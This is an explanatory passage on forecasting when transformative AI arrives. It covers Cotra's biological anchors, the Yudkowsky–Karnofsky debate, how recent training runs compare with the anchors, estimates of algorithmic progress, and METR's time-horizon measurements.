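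The computing power of a mouse brain with 300 billion synapses works out to 10¹² FLOP/s, which adds up to 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP over a two-year life. Training GPT-3 used more than a thousand times as much computation, though GPT-3 learned from text, which a mouse does not.

Cotra assigned 90 percent probability to the six anchors combined and 10 percent to the possibility that all of them were too low. She then projected when a developer could afford each amount of computation, based on trends in spending, computing prices and algorithmic progress (the fall in the computation needed to reach a given performance). Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* that her model gave a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. In 2022 she moved her own median to 2040.

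### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, attacked the method in 2021 in an imagined dialogue that begins in 1988 with the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec had estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, extended the trend in computer speeds and predicted human-level AI for around 2010. In 2008, supercomputers reached the speed he had named, but human-level AI did not follow.

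According to Yudkowsky, the date human-level AI arrives depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at that level of knowledge. Only the available computing power makes a smooth graph. He compares computing power with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects human-level AI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts.

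He argues that a brain's FLOP/s is no better a guide, because machines use computation very differently. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times per second, so a brain has to do many things in parallel. A chip can do a billion steps per second in sequence, which allows methods that a brain can't use. Someone who understood intelligence well could therefore build it with much less computation than a brain uses.

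Yudkowsky also doubted that the estimate is an upper limit, because a brain-sized model might not work. He expected that the GPT design, scaled up to human size and trained with the methods of 2021, would stop improving not far above GPT-3. He was suspicious of a median 30 years away because AI forecasts often give that figure.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, replied that Yudkowsky had misread the report as a prediction of how people will build AI. Karnofsky reads it as a soft upper limit on when they will build it. By the time a developer can afford to train a brain-sized model by brute force, somebody will probably have done so or found a cheaper method. Cotra makes the same argument in the report. The argument holds even if machines use computation quite differently from brains, provided that engineers use it at least as well.

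Karnofsky also responded to the comparison with energy, saying he would take a power anchor seriously if AI had improved steadily as it used more power, and if systems had begun to show insect-like abilities when they used about as much power as an insect. He thought both conditions were roughly true of computation. He conceded that the report gave people who expected AI sooner on other grounds no reason to change their minds.

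Their disagreement is about whether larger versions of existing designs would keep getting better. If they would, a brain's computation puts a rough limit on how late human-level AI can arrive; otherwise it sets no limit. Models have kept improving while their training computation grew more than a thousandfold, which supports Karnofsky's view. But developers also changed how they train models, notably by adding reinforcement learning, so nobody has run the experiment Yudkowsky described.

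Yudkowsky was closer on the date. He thought Cotra's dates were too late, while Karnofsky's median was around 2060. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that Yudkowsky was right for a reason he didn't expect. Yudkowsky thought researchers would replace deep learning with something better before the 2050s, but deep learning progressed faster than Cotra had assumed.

### Training runs compared with the anchors

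Developers have passed the plain lifetime anchor. The largest published estimate of a model's training computation is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. That is 500 times the lifetime anchor and five times the anchor in Carlsmith's high case. Leading companies rarely publish this number, so the Grok 4 figure is an outside estimate, and newer models may have used more.

The sizes of open models confirm the order of magnitude. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, that comes to about 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the lifetime anchor, not counting reinforcement learning.

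With present methods, then, a human lifetime of computation is not enough to produce an AI system that can do everything a person can. Estimates of the brain's computation could still be right, because a child is born with a brain that evolution has already shaped, whereas a model starts from random weights and has to learn everything in training. Some of the 500-fold excess may make up for what evolution had already done, and some may come from less efficient learning.

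Comparing Grok 4 with Cotra's medians also requires an adjustment, because she stated them for the methods of 2020 and a FLOP now goes further. The figures in Astral Codex Ten put algorithmic progress at about threefold per year. Over five years, that makes Grok 4's training equivalent to about 243 times as many FLOP in 2020, or 1.2 × 10²⁹:

| Anchor | FLOP with 2020 methods | Grok 4's actual FLOP ÷ anchor | Grok 4's adjusted FLOP ÷ anchor |
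|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, Cotra's median | 10²⁸ | 0.05 | 12 |
| Neural network, short tasks | 10³¹ | 0.00005 | 0.012 |

Grok 4's training compute exceeds Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor when adjusted for algorithmic progress, but falls well short of it without the adjustment. Whether developers have passed the anchor therefore depends on the estimate of algorithmic progress, which is harder to measure directly than the number of chips in a data centre.

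Cotra's forecast also went wrong on algorithmic progress. She relied mainly on a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who measured how much computation networks needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. The requirement fell 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. Cotra expected slower progress towards transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise for something nobody has built. She assumed halving times of about three years and a total improvement of around 100-fold by 2100. At a threefold improvement per year, the requirement halves in under eight months and a 100-fold improvement takes just over four years.

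Later research found that the rate of algorithmic progress differs by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks, and matching AlexNet was an easy one. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised her for treating algorithmic progress as a fixed value instead of a range, which made the forecast look more certain than it was.

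More computing power and better algorithms together produced growth of 10.7-fold per year, compared with the 3.6-fold Cotra had expected. Alexander describes the problem as crossing about twelve orders of magnitude, which takes 22 years at 3.6-fold per year and 12 years at 10.7-fold. Starting in 2020, the date therefore moves from 2042 to 2032. Cotra's median was later than this simple division suggests because she also expected growth to slow down.

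With growth of 10.7-fold per year, using 100 trillion synapses instead of 200 trillion shifts the lifetime anchor by only three and a half months. The range between Carlsmith's low and high cases corresponds to about four years. These shifts are twice as large for the neural-network anchors, because a larger model also needs more training data.

### What forecasters use now

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a new version of Cotra's model that included the possibility of AI speeding up AI research. His median date was 2043. Two years later John Crox checked Davidson's assumptions against the growth measured between 2020 and 2025, and the model gave 2030 when he used the measured figures. Alexander notes that replacing all the anchors with a single one, a human brain that learns from tasks lasting hours to days, would hardly have changed Cotra's result. Davidson's model still needs a guess at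 the computation required for human-level AI, but the date it gives now depends mostly on growth rates.

Many forecasters have stopped estimating that total and instead use measurements of what AI systems can do. The research organisation METR gives AI systems tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each takes a skilled person. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes half of the time. Forecasters extend the trend in time horizons to estimate when it will reach a length they consider important. Cotra had used task length to estimate how much computation training would take. METR measures the length of tasks that systems can complete, so forecasts based on its results don't require data about neurons.

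AI Futures, a forecasting group, guesses that AI could seriously speed up its own development once its time horizon is between a few weeks and a few months. In the spring of 2026, METR put the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a model by the American company Anthropic, at 16 hours or more. As an illustration, a horizon that started at 16 hours would need three to five doublings to reach between three weeks of work (120 hours) and three months (500 hours). If it doubled every four months, it would get there between spring and late 2027. If it doubled every seven months, it would get there between late 2027 and early 2029.

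This method also has weaknesses. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the latest models are at the edge of what it can measure. A system that succeeds half of the time may also be far from dependable. The target horizon is a guess, as FLOP per spike was. According to Astral Codex Ten, a horizon of a few weeks in real work might correspond to a very different number on METR's graph. At a doubling time of four months, raising the target from a month of work to a year adds more than a year to the forecast.
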